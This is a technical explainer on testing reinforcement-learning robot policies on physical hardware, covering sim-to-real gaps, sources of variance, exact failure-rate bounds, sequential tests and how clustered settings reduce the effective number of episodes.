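# Testing reinforcement learning policies on physical robots before deployment: episode counts, variance across settings, and safety

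## What a test on the real robot measures

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In robotics, the result is a *policy*, a learned function that maps what the robot senses (such as its joint angles and the position of an object on a table) to its next action. Most training takes place in a physics simulator, where thousands of copies of the robot can run at once without damaging any hardware. Before deployment, engineers usually run the policy on the physical robot a few dozen times, under a handful of conditions, and count the successes. They rely on that count to decide whether to deploy the policy, and they can easily conclude more than a few dozen runs support, especially about safety.

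### An arm that pushes a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a seven-jointed robot arm entirely in simulation to push a puck across a table to a target. They then ran their best policy 28 times on the real arm.

Each of those runs is an *episode*, which starts from a reset and lasts until the policy succeeds, fails, runs out of time or an operator stops it. Peng and colleagues started the arm in a default pose, put the puck at a random spot within a 30 cm square, and gave the policy 200 control steps, or about eight seconds. The *goal* is the target set for that one episode, here a random point on the table. An episode was a *success* if the puck ended within 7 cm of the goal. The policy no longer learns during the test, though it may keep a short memory within an episode, as theirs did.

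The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and it is a finer measure than success. In this task the reward was −1 for every step with the puck off the target and 0 for every step with the puck on it. Ignoring the discount that training applies to later rewards, a successful run that gets the puck to the target after 60 steps and keeps it there has a return of about −60. A run that gets it there at the last moment also succeeds, but has a return near −200. If the puck rests on the target for a while and then slides off, the return is middling and the run is a failure. The reward does not depend on how hard the arm presses on the table, so neither return nor success measures *violations*, which are events that break a stated safety limit whether or not the task succeeds.

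A *setting* is one configuration of the robot and its surroundings, such as a particular arm, table and puck of roughly 200 grams, kept the same over several episodes. One setting can include many goals, so a team with 50 runs could test 50 goals in one setting or ten goals in each of five settings. A paper might describe both as "50 trials", although they are quite different tests. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change from the normal setting, made to see how the policy copes. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which lowered the friction and altered the contact with the table. The success rate was 0.91 with the packet and 0.89 without it.

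### Why only fifty

Fifty pushing episodes of eight seconds each add up to less than seven minutes of motion. Most of the work comes between episodes, when somebody has to put the object back, return the arm to its starting pose and judge the result. Early real-robot benchmarks needed a person to set the scene before every run, as *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) recounts, and careful protocols still rely on human raters. AutoEval, one of the best-known automatic systems, needs a newly trained reset policy and success detector for each task. Even *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which describes a farm of cheap arms working in parallel, names scene reset as the main manual step still to remove.

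*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue, so someone has to supervise. The motors also wear out. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), which considers robots that keep practising after deployment, objects to budgets that count an 18-second attempt the same as a 48-second one. It proposes counting elapsed time, joint travel (a stand-in for motor wear) and every human intervention instead.

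Tests on physical robots use few trials, and 50 is relatively many. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports between 8 and 24 hardware runs per task, with manual resets, for policies that reinforcement learning had improved in simulation. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests an arm controlled by a large language model, uses three per task. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats 100 trials as a strict limit, to be used sparingly.

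### What simulation leaves open

Peng and colleagues tested four pushing policies in simulation and on the physical arm. Their results show the difficulty of relying on simulation alone, even though a simulator could run a policy ten thousand times overnight. Each simulated figure comes from 100 episodes, with the physics parameters redrawn for every episode.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the arm | Runs on the arm |
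|---|---|---|---|
| Network with memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| No memory, but sees its last eight states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| No memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| No memory, trained with one fixed set of physics | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

The order is the same in both columns. The gap between them is not: it runs from 2 points to 51, so there is no standard discount that would turn a simulated success rate into a real one. (The hardware column has its own weakness. The difference between 0.89 and 0.70 looks large, but with 28 and 20 runs it is only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could produce without much trouble.)

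The gap between simulation and hardware is sometimes small. In *ViTacGen*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train an arm to push household objects, then made 50 real runs per object. The success rate was 84% in simulation and 76% on hardware for a tea box, 81% and 82% for a meat can, and 86% in both for a mug. But they needed the hardware runs to know that the simulator was accurate.

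More recent work rebuilds the real scene in the simulator and compares results from the two. Here too, simulation predicts the ranking of policies better than their success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), which tested policies trained from demonstrations, the reconstruction ranked three policies correctly on both tasks but underestimated their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points in every case but one. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two manipulation policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and simulation picked the real winner in eight. In the ninth, the policies nearly tied on the real robot, at 40% and 35%, but scored 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that any report of simulated results state whether paired real trials exist, and how many.

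### Four reasons why results differ

If the team repeats its test and gets a different success rate, there are four places to look.

One source of variation is the *training seed*, the number that starts the random processes that set the network's initial weights, the order of its experience, and the noise in its exploration. The same code run with two different seeds produces two policies that may behave quite differently.

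Results also depend on the setting, meaning the robot and its surroundings. In *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a real arm pushed a T-shaped block with a 143-gram weight fixed to it. One policy had been trained in simulation with the weight's position varied from the bottom of the block to the top, a common way to make policies robust. It succeeded in 19 of 24 runs with the weight at the bottom but only 5 of 21 with the weight at the top, even though training had covered both positions. Testing only with the weight at the bottom would not have revealed the low success rate at the top.

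Settings can also change unintentionally. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on a physical robot of shirt-folding policies trained by imitation. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four marked starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same policy failed all eight runs, two from each arrangement, even though it had never failed before from two of them.

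The same experiment illustrates the remaining two sources. Success depended heavily on the *goal or starting state*. Before the reorganisation, the policy succeeded in every run from two of those four arrangements, but in only 3 of 10 runs from the other two. Each arrangement had five runs, so at least one of the other two must have produced both successes and failures, which shows the effect of *chance within an episode*. This effect can't be eliminated on hardware, because nobody can restore exactly the same state twice. *CLIFT* (2026) lists small differences in object placement, lighting and hardware wear among the causes, and says they can change the difficulty of a task considerably. Pushing is especially prone to this kind of chance, because friction varies across an object's surface and the motion is very sensitive to the first contact.

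The tester partly decides what counts as a setting and what counts as part of the starting state. *VOFA* (2026), which transferred a humanoid pushing policy from simulation to hardware, treats the load on the object as a setting, with five runs at each of four loads. It varies the goal position separately, with ten runs per configuration. A team that drew a new load before every run would have made the load part of the starting state. It could then report an average over loads, but it would have too few runs at any one load to learn much about the heavy ones.

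### One policy, or the recipe that made it

The older literature on reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning is mostly about the first source, the training seed. The usual starting point is *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018). *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) cites it for the observation that even hardware scheduling can have an outsized effect on results. Bjorck and colleagues trained the same algorithm in simulation with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On a walking task, several runs never learned to walk, and those outliers accounted for most of the spread. The uncertainty from scoring each finished policy on a limited number of episodes was small by comparison.

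Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, noted that many papers comparing algorithms trained each one only a handful of times and reported a single average, without indicating whether new training runs would give a similar result. They recommended reporting confidence intervals computed over runs, and summary scores that a few outliers cannot dominate.

All of this is sound for evaluating algorithms. Other people will train with an algorithm again using other seeds, so they need to know how much the results vary. The team with the arm has finished training and will install one set of weights, and the seeds it did not use don't affect what those weights will do.

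Let *p*(π, *s*, *g*) be the probability that policy π succeeds in setting *s* with goal and starting state *g*. A deployment test holds π fixed and estimates the average of *p* over the settings and goals the robot will meet. A study of seeds also averages over all the policies that the algorithm might have produced. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) makes this distinction, with one set of measures for variation across training runs and another for variation across repeated runs of a fixed policy after learning.

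Hardware papers sometimes combine results from several trained policies into one figure. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), each real-robot figure for a simulation-trained policy averages 5 seeds with 20 physical episodes each. The total of 100 episodes is large for the field, but if the seeds are training seeds, as they normally are, each of the five policies was tested on only 20. An average of 80% could mean that all five policies succeed four times in five, or that four never fail and one never works. The average is the right number for judging the training method, but someone about to install one of the policies needs the results of that policy's own 20 episodes. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports a plus-or-minus margin over three seeds, with 50 hardware trials for each. That margin describes how results differ between seeds, not how much any single policy varies from run to run.

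Training seeds matter again if the team retrains. A new training run produces a new policy, even from unchanged code, and the 50 test runs measured the old one.

### Three uses for the same fifty runs

When a team wants to know which of two candidate policies is better, using the same conditions for both matters more than using typical conditions. Unusually good lighting in the laboratory helps both candidates, so much of the advantage cancels in the comparison. For the same reason, a team can still choose well using a simulator whose scores are 10 points too low. *CLIFT* reuses a fixed set of layouts for every model, six for one task and ten for another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the candidates within one session, with an evaluator who does not know which is running.

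At other times, a team has one policy and wants to estimate its average success rate in use. The test conditions then have to resemble those of the job, because their effect doesn't cancel out as it can when two policies are compared under the same conditions. Six layouts chosen to span the workspace are fine for a comparison, but their average is a forecast only if the robot will meet such layouts in similar proportions. Practical limits can make realistic conditions hard to reproduce. In *Support-Constrained RL*, the real starting positions generally covered a narrower range than the simulated ones, because operators could only use setups that fit the workspace and that they could place reliably. For several tasks, they kept an object such as the target cup in one place. The resulting success rates hold for that narrower range.

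The team may also want to know how often the policy does harm. A success rate doesn't show this, because the usual scoring groups harm with ordinary failure. *RoboSnap* (2026), for example, marks a run as a failure whether it ends in a severe collision or runs out of steps. Harm therefore has to be recorded separately. It is also likely to be rarer than failure, so fifty runs are very few for estimating its rate. A policy that breaks something once in a hundred runs has about a 60% chance of completing fifty without an incident.

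## How many episodes it takes to bound a failure rate

If a policy completes fifty episodes without a failure, it could still have a failure rate of one in a hundred, but it almost certainly doesn't fail half the time. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, which lies between those two. A *failure* here can be any event that the team decided beforehand to count, such as a missed target or a broken cup.

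### A clean record

Suppose the policy fails with the same probability *p* in every episode, and one episode has no influence on the next. The policy gets through one episode with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team picks a probability that it considers too small to take seriously, by convention 5%, and finds the failure rate at which a clean record would be that unlikely:

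(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After fifty episodes without a failure, the one-sided 95% *upper bound* on the failure rate is 5.8% ("one-sided" because the team only worries about the rate being too high). Any policy that fails more often than that had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A policy that never fails will always produce the same record, and one that fails 3% of the time will produce it in about one test out of five.

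The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Gao and colleagues give both the exact bound and this approximation in their survey.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
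| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The top rows matter most in practice. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered robot hands, almost half of them trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Of the 89 papers that report a real-robot experiment, 19 don't give the number of runs. Among the 39 that give a count for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common count is 10, and a policy that succeeds in all 10 runs could still have a true failure rate of one in four.

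Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of episodes a team must run without a failure. It needs 59 to bring the bound down to 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many episodes. At one minute per episode, reaching 0.1% takes about fifty hours, provided that no episode fails.

Raising the confidence of a test takes relatively few extra episodes. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for reinforcement learning policies that a buyer can run but not inspect, and try it in simulation. They separate the failure rate that the buyer can tolerate from the confidence with which the test must establish it. For a tolerable rate of 5%, their method needs about 45 episodes without a failure at 90% confidence, and 90 at 99% confidence. Cutting the chance of a wrong verdict by a factor of ten therefore only doubles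 the number of episodes.

### When some episodes fail

Usually something goes wrong in at least one run. The reasoning stays the same, except that the team now looks for the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* episodes fail. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound. With *k* = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean record. For larger *k* a computer finds it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

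| Failures in 50 episodes | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 6% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 19.9% |

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half. To get the bound down to 5%, the team has to plan for 59 episodes if it allows no failures, 93 if it allows one, and 124 if it allows two.

Many textbooks teach a simpler method, the normal approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate p̂. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*). This works reasonably well near 50% but is inaccurate near zero, because it estimates the noise from the observed rate itself. With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the "95% upper bound" is 0%, even after only two episodes.

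A policy that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of completing fifty test episodes without a failure. Whenever that happens, the normal approximation gives a bound of zero, which is wrong, although the method is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. GS and colleagues reject it for this reason and use Clopper–Pearson, whose error rate never exceeds the stated 5%, however small the test.

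The Wilson interval is a popular compromise. It includes every candidate failure rate that lies close enough to the observed result, given the noise that candidate would produce, so it has a sensible width even when every run succeeds. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for every possible result out of ten. Ten successes give a success rate between 72% and 100%, eight give 49% to 94%, and five give 24% to 76%. The trials in that paper are repeated attempts to generate and train a policy, not robot episodes, but the interval depends only on the counts. Wilson intervals are approximate. After fifty clean episodes, the one-sided version gives an upper bound of 5.1%, a little lower than the exact 5.8%. The difference hardly matters when reporting a success rate, but somebody who has to certify a failure rate should use the exact bound.

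### Starting from a prior

These bounds describe how rarely a policy that fails more than 5% of the time would have produced the same record. They don't give the probability that the policy's failure rate is below 5%. To get that probability, the team needs a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what it believed about the failure rate before the test. The team then updates the prior with the episode results.

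A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* failures in *n* episodes, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1, and its average is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate in the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. In one of its examples, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, so the estimate is above zero even for the sensor that missed none. Robotics papers have also begun to report results this way. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) plots the whole beta distribution beside each success rate, for both simulated and real runs.

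After fifty clean episodes, the uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 1.9% and a 95% probability that the rate is below 5.7%, almost the same as the 5.8% from the confidence bound. The two agree because the uniform prior works here like one extra clean episode. Other priors can give quite different answers. For example, a team whose policy did well in simulation might start from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has an average failure rate of 5%.

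| Clean episodes | 95% limit, uniform prior | 95% limit, optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.29% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 1,000 episodes, but with ten it changes the limit by a factor of more than two, because the optimistic prior is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 18 clean episodes. A team that uses the optimistic prior and then runs ten real episodes is relying mostly on episodes that never took place. This may be legitimate if the simulator has a good record on similar tasks, but then the report must also include the evidence for the simulator. The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it assigns a 50% chance to the policy failing more often than it succeeds, which few teams believe about a policy they are about to put on a robot.

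### From a rate to a day's work

A robot that performs 500 episodes a day with a failure rate of 0.3% will average 1.5 failures a day and fail at least once on 78% of days. A team needs 1,000 episodes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 0.3%. After only 50 such episodes, the upper bound is 5.8%, or 29 failures a day. The policy's actual failure rate may be far below these bounds.

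Suppose the customer can accept one failure a month, which is one in 15,000 episodes. The team would need about 45,000 episodes without a failure to establish that the policy fails no more often than that. At one minute per episode, the robot would have to run day and night for a month, and if it failed even once, 45,000 episodes would no longer be enough.

Werling and colleagues describe the same difficulty for cars. Engineers who treat the vehicle as a black box and drive it until they have enough evidence would need a substantial fleet and many years. They propose building the system from redundant parts and testing the parts instead. Their system has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Combining the estimates for the three sensors from 1,000 encounters gives a probability of about 1 in 90,000 that the system misses a pedestrian. Reaching a similar figure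 by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

Nearly all of this saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If two sensors failed together in one encounter in 10,000, perhaps because of heavy spray, the system would fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case. The method also works only if engineers can test the system's parts separately, which they can't do with a single network that turns camera images into joint commands.

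### Telling two policies apart

Choosing between two policies also takes more episodes than most teams run. Gao and colleagues calculate that each policy needs about 356 trials to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. This assumes a test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the real one.

With 50 episodes per policy, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of 9.5 points, almost as large as the 10-point difference the team is looking for. So the worse policy will match or beat the better one in about one comparison out of six. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

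Abuelsamen considers a larger gap of 20 percentage points, which 20 trials per policy are too few to distinguish from chance. It helps to test in matched pairs, where both policies attempt the same goal from the same starting state and the team counts only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. Assuming this happens in 30% of pairs, 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference at conventional error rates. More frequent disagreement would require more pairs, and Abuelsamen found no published figure for how often policies disagree.

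Abuelsamen proposes a protocol, which nobody has yet carried out, for comparing two policies on three tasks, including a set of unfamiliar objects. It requires 942 real runs, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring.

### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds above assume that the team fixed the number of episodes in advance. They don't allow for looking at the results along the way and stopping at a convenient moment, which is a strong temptation when tests are this expensive.

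Adding episodes after a failure raises the chance of passing a policy that doesn't meet the target. A team might plan 59 episodes to show a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, and see one failure. Because 93 episodes with one failure would also meet the target, the team runs another 34, all without failure, and reports the 5% bound at 95% confidence. Either number of episodes would be valid if chosen beforehand, but this team gave its policy two chances to pass. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing after 59 episodes and a further 2.6% chance of failing the first check and passing after 93, for a total of 7.5%. If the team would also have continued to 124 episodes after a second failure, the total is 9.3%, nearly twice the 5% error implied by 95% confidence. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyRank* that the same effect occurs in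 comparisons of policies, where an evaluator who may stop at will reports too many false differences.

A *sequential test* repairs this by setting a standard of evidence that holds at every moment, so the team can look after each episode and stop whenever it likes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built one for comparing an old policy with a new one. It works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and runs both policies once. The stake then changes according to

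new stake = old stake × (1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy)),

where scores lie between 0 and 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which the evaluator must choose before seeing the result. With ξ = 0.5, the stake grows by half if the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, halves in the opposite case, and stays the same if they tie. If the new policy is really no better, these bets are at best fair, and the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that a stake of 1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the evaluator stops when the stake reaches 20 and declares the new policy better, with at most a 5% chance of error no matter how often anyone looked. At ξ = 0.5 this takes eight wins without a loss.

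The same idea works for the failure rate of a single policy. The evaluator bets against the claim that the policy fails at least 5% of the time. If the evaluator bets the whole stake on every episode, each success multiplies it by 1/0.95 and a failure reduces it to zero, so it reaches 20 times its starting value after 59 successes in a row. This is equivalent to the ordinary zero-failure test. If the evaluator bets only half the current stake on each episode, a failure halves the stake and the test can continue. Reaching 20 times the starting value then takes 116 successes if there are no failures, about twice as many as before, or 143 successes if there is one failure.

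### What early stopping has saved

Sequential tests save trials mostly when the difference between policies is large, because the evidence then builds up quickly. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier method that saved up to 32% of trials. Snyder and colleagues applied their sequential test to results that another group had already collected and worked out when the testing could have stopped. The hardware data came from a comparison of two manipulation policies, both trained from demonstrations, with 50 runs per policy on each of five tasks, or 500 in all.

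Snyder and colleagues also looked at what the evaluator records. Recording only success or failure discards information about partial progress. If one policy completes five of six steps and the other never moves, both have failed and the comparison is a tie. For these tasks, the evaluators had divided the work into steps before testing, which gave six to eight possible scores per task. The table compares how many runs per policy were needed by their test on graded scores and by STEP, the most efficient of the sequential tests they tried on plain success and failure.

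| Hardware task | Success or failure only | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear counter | 23 | 16 |
| Cut apple | no decision in 50 | 29 |
| Clean litter | no decision in 50 | 36 |
| Bike rotor | no decision in 50 | no decision in 50 |
| All runs, both policies | 376 | 286 |

Stopping early cut the number of runs from 500 to 376, and graded scores cut it further to 286. An older sequential test needed 260 runs on the same graded scores, slightly fewer than the new one, so most of the second reduction comes from the scores rather than the particular test. The gain was larger in simulation, where the success-or-failure test needed 1,280 of 2,000 planned runs and the graded test needed 598.

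Using a finer score, such as the return, doesn't guarantee that a comparison will need few runs. Snyder and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning policies by their return, though only in simulation. On most tasks their test easily distinguished two policies trained with different algorithms, sometimes after only eight runs of each. On one balancing task, where results varied widely between episodes, it needed 267 runs per policy, and the older test needed 677.

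When a task is so hard that every policy fails, graded scores can still provide evidence about which policy came closest to succeeding. In simulated tests in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), three policies trained on real-world demonstrations all had a success rate of 0% on the most complex tasks, but their average graded scores were 0.12, 0.09 and 0.09.

Graded scores, however, measure which policy makes more progress on average, so a policy that reliably completes five steps out of six can beat one that finishes the job half the time and otherwise does nothing. They also don't help much with bounding the rate of rare failures. GS and colleagues bound a policy's average reward with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score with a known minimum and maximum but gives a much looser bound because it is so general. For fifty episodes without a failure, it gives an upper bound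 of 17.3% on the failure rate, three times the exact bound.

Comparing more than two policies raises the risk of a false result, because the number of pairs grows quickly. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and a 5% chance of error on each would make at least one false result likely. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally between the pairs, which makes each comparison harder to decide. Badithela and colleagues also divide the error between pairs, but they reassign it as testing proceeds. Once a pair is decided, its share goes to the remaining pairs, and the evaluator spends the next runs on policies that still need them. They tried this on more than 7,000 hardware runs of over 20 policies. For one set of four policies, a complete ranking took about half as many runs as with the Bonferroni correction.

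The method can also use simulation to predict which pairs will be easy. A bad prediction may waste runs but can't invalidate the ranking. In a towel-folding test, a good prediction only reduced the number of runs from 204 to 195.

In the same data, from a public benchmark of seven policies, the standard version of the method could separate the two worst policies from the rest but could not order the top five, even after 5,106 hardware runs. The top five had average scores between 0.40 and 0.46. The benchmark's own leaderboard method still ranked all seven.

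### What the bounds take for granted

Every figure so far assumes that the episodes are independent. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, and GS and colleagues reset theirs to a fresh random state before each episode. On hardware, conditions drift as motors warm up, gripper pads wear down, and the daylight changes. Episodes that share a setting also tend to succeed or fail together, so fifty of them can give only as much information as a far smaller number of independent episodes. Werling and colleagues check for drift in a model of their sensors by plotting its errors in the order of the experiments. A robotics team can plot its failures the same way, and failures that all fall in the last hour would suggest drift.

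The test episodes must also cover the conditions of use in the right proportions. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the engineers re-enact a rare traffic situation 1,000 times on a test track, each time with details drawn at random from the distribution they found in data from cars on the road. Robot tests seldom match the conditions of use this closely. Suppose a team runs fifty episodes without a failure, all with light objects, but one job in ten will involve a heavy one. The 5.8% bound applies only to the light objects. The policy might drop every heavy object, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 15%.

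Pooling tasks raises a similar issue. Twenty-five episodes without a failure on each of two tasks bound the failure rate at 5.8% for an equal mix of the two, but at 11.3% for either task alone. *Memory Without Curation* pools its tasks this way and notes that results from different tasks are not strictly draws from one distribution.

Finally, the policy has to stay the same throughout the test. If a team adjusts it after a failed episode, the result is a new policy, just as with retraining, and the count goes back to zero. Repeated restarts also make a lucky pass more likely. If a team tests ten versions that each fail 5% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one completes 59 clean episodes by luck, and the team will keep that version. Werling and colleagues advise restricting developers' access to the validation data so that the results can't influence the design. A robotics team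 can get much the same protection by choosing its final version first and then running 59 new episodes on it.

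## Several goals in each setting: how to divide a fixed number of runs

Changing an arm's payload requires stopping the arm, bolting on a weight and checking that nothing is loose. Changing the surface may mean replacing the table top. Changing the goal takes seconds, so teams usually prepare a few settings and run many goals in each. This adds episodes quickly, but because they share a setting, they provide less information than the same number of episodes spread across different settings.

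Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, add the cost of running each episode to the cost of switching between tasks. The episode cost can include execution time, supervision and the reset. The switching cost is typically larger, because someone has to rearrange the scene or even change robots. They treat the cost per episode as fixed but acknowledge that a failed episode may cost more, for example when somebody has to clean up spilled milk.

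### Where the error in the average comes from

Suppose a team tests *m* settings and tries *g* new goals in each. The score of the episode with goal *j* in setting *i* is 1 for success and 0 for failure (a graded score works too). It has three parts:

score = μ + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all the settings and goals the robot will meet, which is what the team wants to know. The term *b*ᵢ is how much easier or harder setting *i* is than the average setting, and all *g* episodes in that setting share it. The term *e*ᵢⱼ covers everything else, including the difficulty of the goal and chance within the episode. The variance of *b*ᵢ is the *between-setting variance*, *B*, and the variance of *e*ᵢⱼ is the *within-setting variance*, *W*.

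The average of all *mg* scores contains *m* separate values of *b* but *mg* separate values of *e*. Averaging independent values divides their variance by how many there are, and the variances of independent parts add up, so

variance of the overall mean = *B*/*m* + *W*/(*mg*).

Adding settings reduces both terms of the error variance, *B*/*m* and *W*/(*mg*), but adding goals per setting reduces only the second. A team with two payloads therefore has an error variance of at least *B*/2, whether it runs ten goals with each payload or a thousand.

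This assumes that the tested settings are a fair sample of a wider range. If the robot will only ever carry the two payloads in the test, and will carry them equally often, the *B*/*m* term disappears because the test already covers every setting. The team should then test as many goals as it can.

### What another goal in the same setting is worth

The *intraclass correlation*, *r* = *B*/(*B* + *W*), is the share of the total variance that lies between settings. It is also the correlation between the scores of two episodes in the same setting. It ranges from 0, when the setting makes no difference, to 1, when every goal in a setting has the same outcome, so one goal per setting is enough.

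Success rates can differ greatly between settings even when *r* is moderate. A policy that succeeds 98% of the time in half of all settings and 62% in the other half averages 80%. Its *r* is only 0.2, because most of the variance in a list of successes and failures comes from individual episodes.

In terms of *r*, the variance of the overall mean becomes

((*B* + *W*)/(*mg*)) × (1 + (*g* − 1)*r*).

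If every episode had its own fresh setting, the variance would be just (*B* + *W*)/(*mg*). Sharing settings multiplies it by 1 + (*g* − 1)*r*, which is equivalent to having fewer episodes. The *effective number of episodes* is therefore

*mg*/(1 + (*g* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.2, ten goals in one setting are worth 3.6 independent episodes, and fifty are worth 4.6. One setting never reaches 5, however many goals it has. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which applies the same formula to human preference ratings, rearranges it to show that matching *n*₀ independent observations takes *n*₀(1 − *r*)/(1 − *n*₀*r*) observations from one group. This number grows without limit as *n*₀ approaches 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.2, matching four independent episodes takes 16 goals in one setting. Together, *m* settings are never worth more than *m*/*r* independent episodes.

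The same correction applies to published sample sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that shared setups, operators or continuous operation may make robot trials correlated, but their sample sizes don't account for this. They give 356 trials per policy for telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one. That would rise to about 1,000 if the policies were tested in different settings, with ten goals per setting and *r* = 0.2. Testing both policies in the same settings would reduce that number.

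Episodes can also depend on each other when nobody resets the scene between them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark of factory work in which a robot does a sequence of jobs, each starting from the scene the last one left behind. A badly placed part can spoil several later jobs. The benchmark treats the whole sequence as one statistical unit, because counting the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty.

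### Twenty-five folded shirts

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested an imitation-trained shirt-folding policy on hardware and published enough detail to estimate *r*. In the full test, they ran the policy five times from each of five starting conditions. Each starting condition counts as a setting here, and the runs within it are repeats rather than new goals, but the arithmetic is the same.

The policy succeeded in 18 of the 25 runs (72%), including every run from three of the conditions. The other 3 successes either all came from one of the remaining two conditions or were split two and one between them. These two possibilities give different values of *r*.

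| | All 3 successes from one condition | Successes divided 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates in the five conditions | 100%, 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 40%, 20% |
| Variance of those five rates | 0.192 | 0.152 |
| Within-condition variance, *W* | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Between-condition variance, *B* | 0.18 | 0.132 |
| Intraclass correlation, *r* | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Effective number of episodes | 6.3 | 7.6 |

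*B* is smaller than the variance of the five rates because rates based on five runs each would differ by chance even if all the conditions were equally hard. Chance adds *W*/5 to the variance on average, and subtracting this leaves *B*.

So the 25 runs give only as much evidence about new starting conditions as 6 to 8 independent runs would. With the same *r*, 24 runs spread over twelve conditions would have been equivalent to 14 or 15 independent runs.

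An easy way to get the right margin of error without estimating *r* is to treat the average for each condition as a single result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this in a hardware test of an imitation-trained policy on many objects, averaging the results from five starting conditions to get each object's score. The standard error of the overall mean is then the standard deviation of the averages divided by √*m*. For the shirts, this is 17 or 20 percentage points, depending on the split, compared with 9 when treating the 25 runs as independent.

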